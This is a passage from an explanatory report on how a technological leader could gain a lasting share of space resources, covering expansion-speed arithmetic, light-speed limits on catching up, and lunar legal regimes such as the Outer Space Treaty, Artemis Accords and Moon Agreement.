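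*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares taking resources in space to earlier periods when countries with a temporary technological advantage consolidated it by seizing land. Taking resources in space could have the same effect without military action. No one else would become poorer in absolute terms, but the ratio of the leader's resources to theirs could rise by many orders of magnitude.

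### Expanding at constant speed

Once an economy has used everything within reach, it can grow only at its frontier. If that frontier moves outward in all directions at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows as the cube of time. The volume therefore increases at a rate proportional to its own 2/3 power, which is the growth law with φ = 2/3. The absolute gap grows without limit while the relative gap tends to 1, as in every case with φ between 0 and 1.

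The table assumes that the leader starts one year before the follower, that useful resources are evenly spread, and that each can use any territory it reaches, even if the other got there first. One unit is the volume that either covers in its first year.

| Years the follower has expanded | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 331 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 30,301 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 3,003,001 | 1.003 |

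Exclusive claims reverse this result. If both start from Earth at the same speed, the follower reaches every star a year after the leader and finds it taken. A one-day lead would have the same effect. The follower keeps only what it owned before the expansion, while the leader's territory grows as the cube of time, so the ratio of their holdings rises for as long as the expansion continues.

A faster follower could still overtake the leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the speed of light limits how much faster the follower can be, so a first mover could begin settling space before anyone can intercept it. How long the lead lasts depends on how close the leader's speed is to that limit. If the leader travels at 99% of the speed of light with a one-year lead, a follower at almost the full speed of light passes it after about a century. At 99.9999%, this takes about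 a million years. The lead matters because about 10 billion galaxies may be within reach, each with around 100 billion stars.

### Who may claim what

The Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* reports that President Trump declared "The Moon Is Ours" on September 6, 2026. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids any country from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way.

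Nelson and Schuman (2026) argue in *Return to the Moon* that, despite the ban, other articles of the treaty let whoever arrives first gain exclusive use of a place. A country may build installations, keep control over them, and require advance notice of visits. Other countries must consult it before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. Nobody knows how long such an occupation could last before it counts as appropriation, but equipment from the Apollo missions has stood on the Moon for more than 50 years.

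The best sites on the Moon are scarce. Near the south pole, craters that never get sunlight may hold ice, and they are close to places with plenty of sunlight. In August 2025, the acting head of NASA said that the United States wanted to get there first and "claim that for America". NASA justified speeding up its plan for a lunar nuclear reactor by warning that China and Russia could declare a keep-out zone if they built one first, according to Zakon.kz's *Названы несколько стран, которым на самом деле принадлежит Луна*, which relays New York Times reporting.

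The rules now under discussion would divide resources in very different ways:

- **Owning only what one extracts.** A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own the resources they recover in space, while denying that this gives the country any sovereignty there. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026), in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, describe how Luxembourg followed with its own law in 2017. Under this rule, each country's share depends on how fast it can mine, as in the shared-stock example.
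- **Safety zones.** The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles, allow zones around lunar operations to prevent interference. They had 76 signatories by October 2026, as International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* reports. If the zones stay small and temporary, they change little. If they become large and permanent, the order of arrival decides who gets what.
- **Common heritage.** The Moon Agreement of 1979 forbids anyone to own resources still in the ground and requires an international body to share the benefits of mining. Followers would then receive income even if they never left Earth. However, only 17 countries joined, and none of them is a major space power.

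The researchers Florian Rabitz and Xiao-Shan Yap have called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon to settle the rules before large-scale mining begins, according to the article *Учёные призвали ввести мораторий на промышленную добычу ресурсов на Луне* (2026). They fear that the first countries to build large infrastructure there will in effect secure territory without claiming it.

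A United Nations working group is drafting principles on space resources and published a new version in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, expects the principles could become the foundation of international law on the subject. However, they are not binding, and member states still have to negotiate them.

Countries may also compete over the rules themselves. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026) models why governments subsidize research that could help their companies seize resources from others in space, even though international law makes governments liable for the damage. In the model, a government does this to get better terms in a treaty that outlaws such conflict. An agreement reached before anyone has a large lead would therefore probably be more equal than one reached afterwards.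 It would also need enforcement that still works against a country with most of the solar system's energy.
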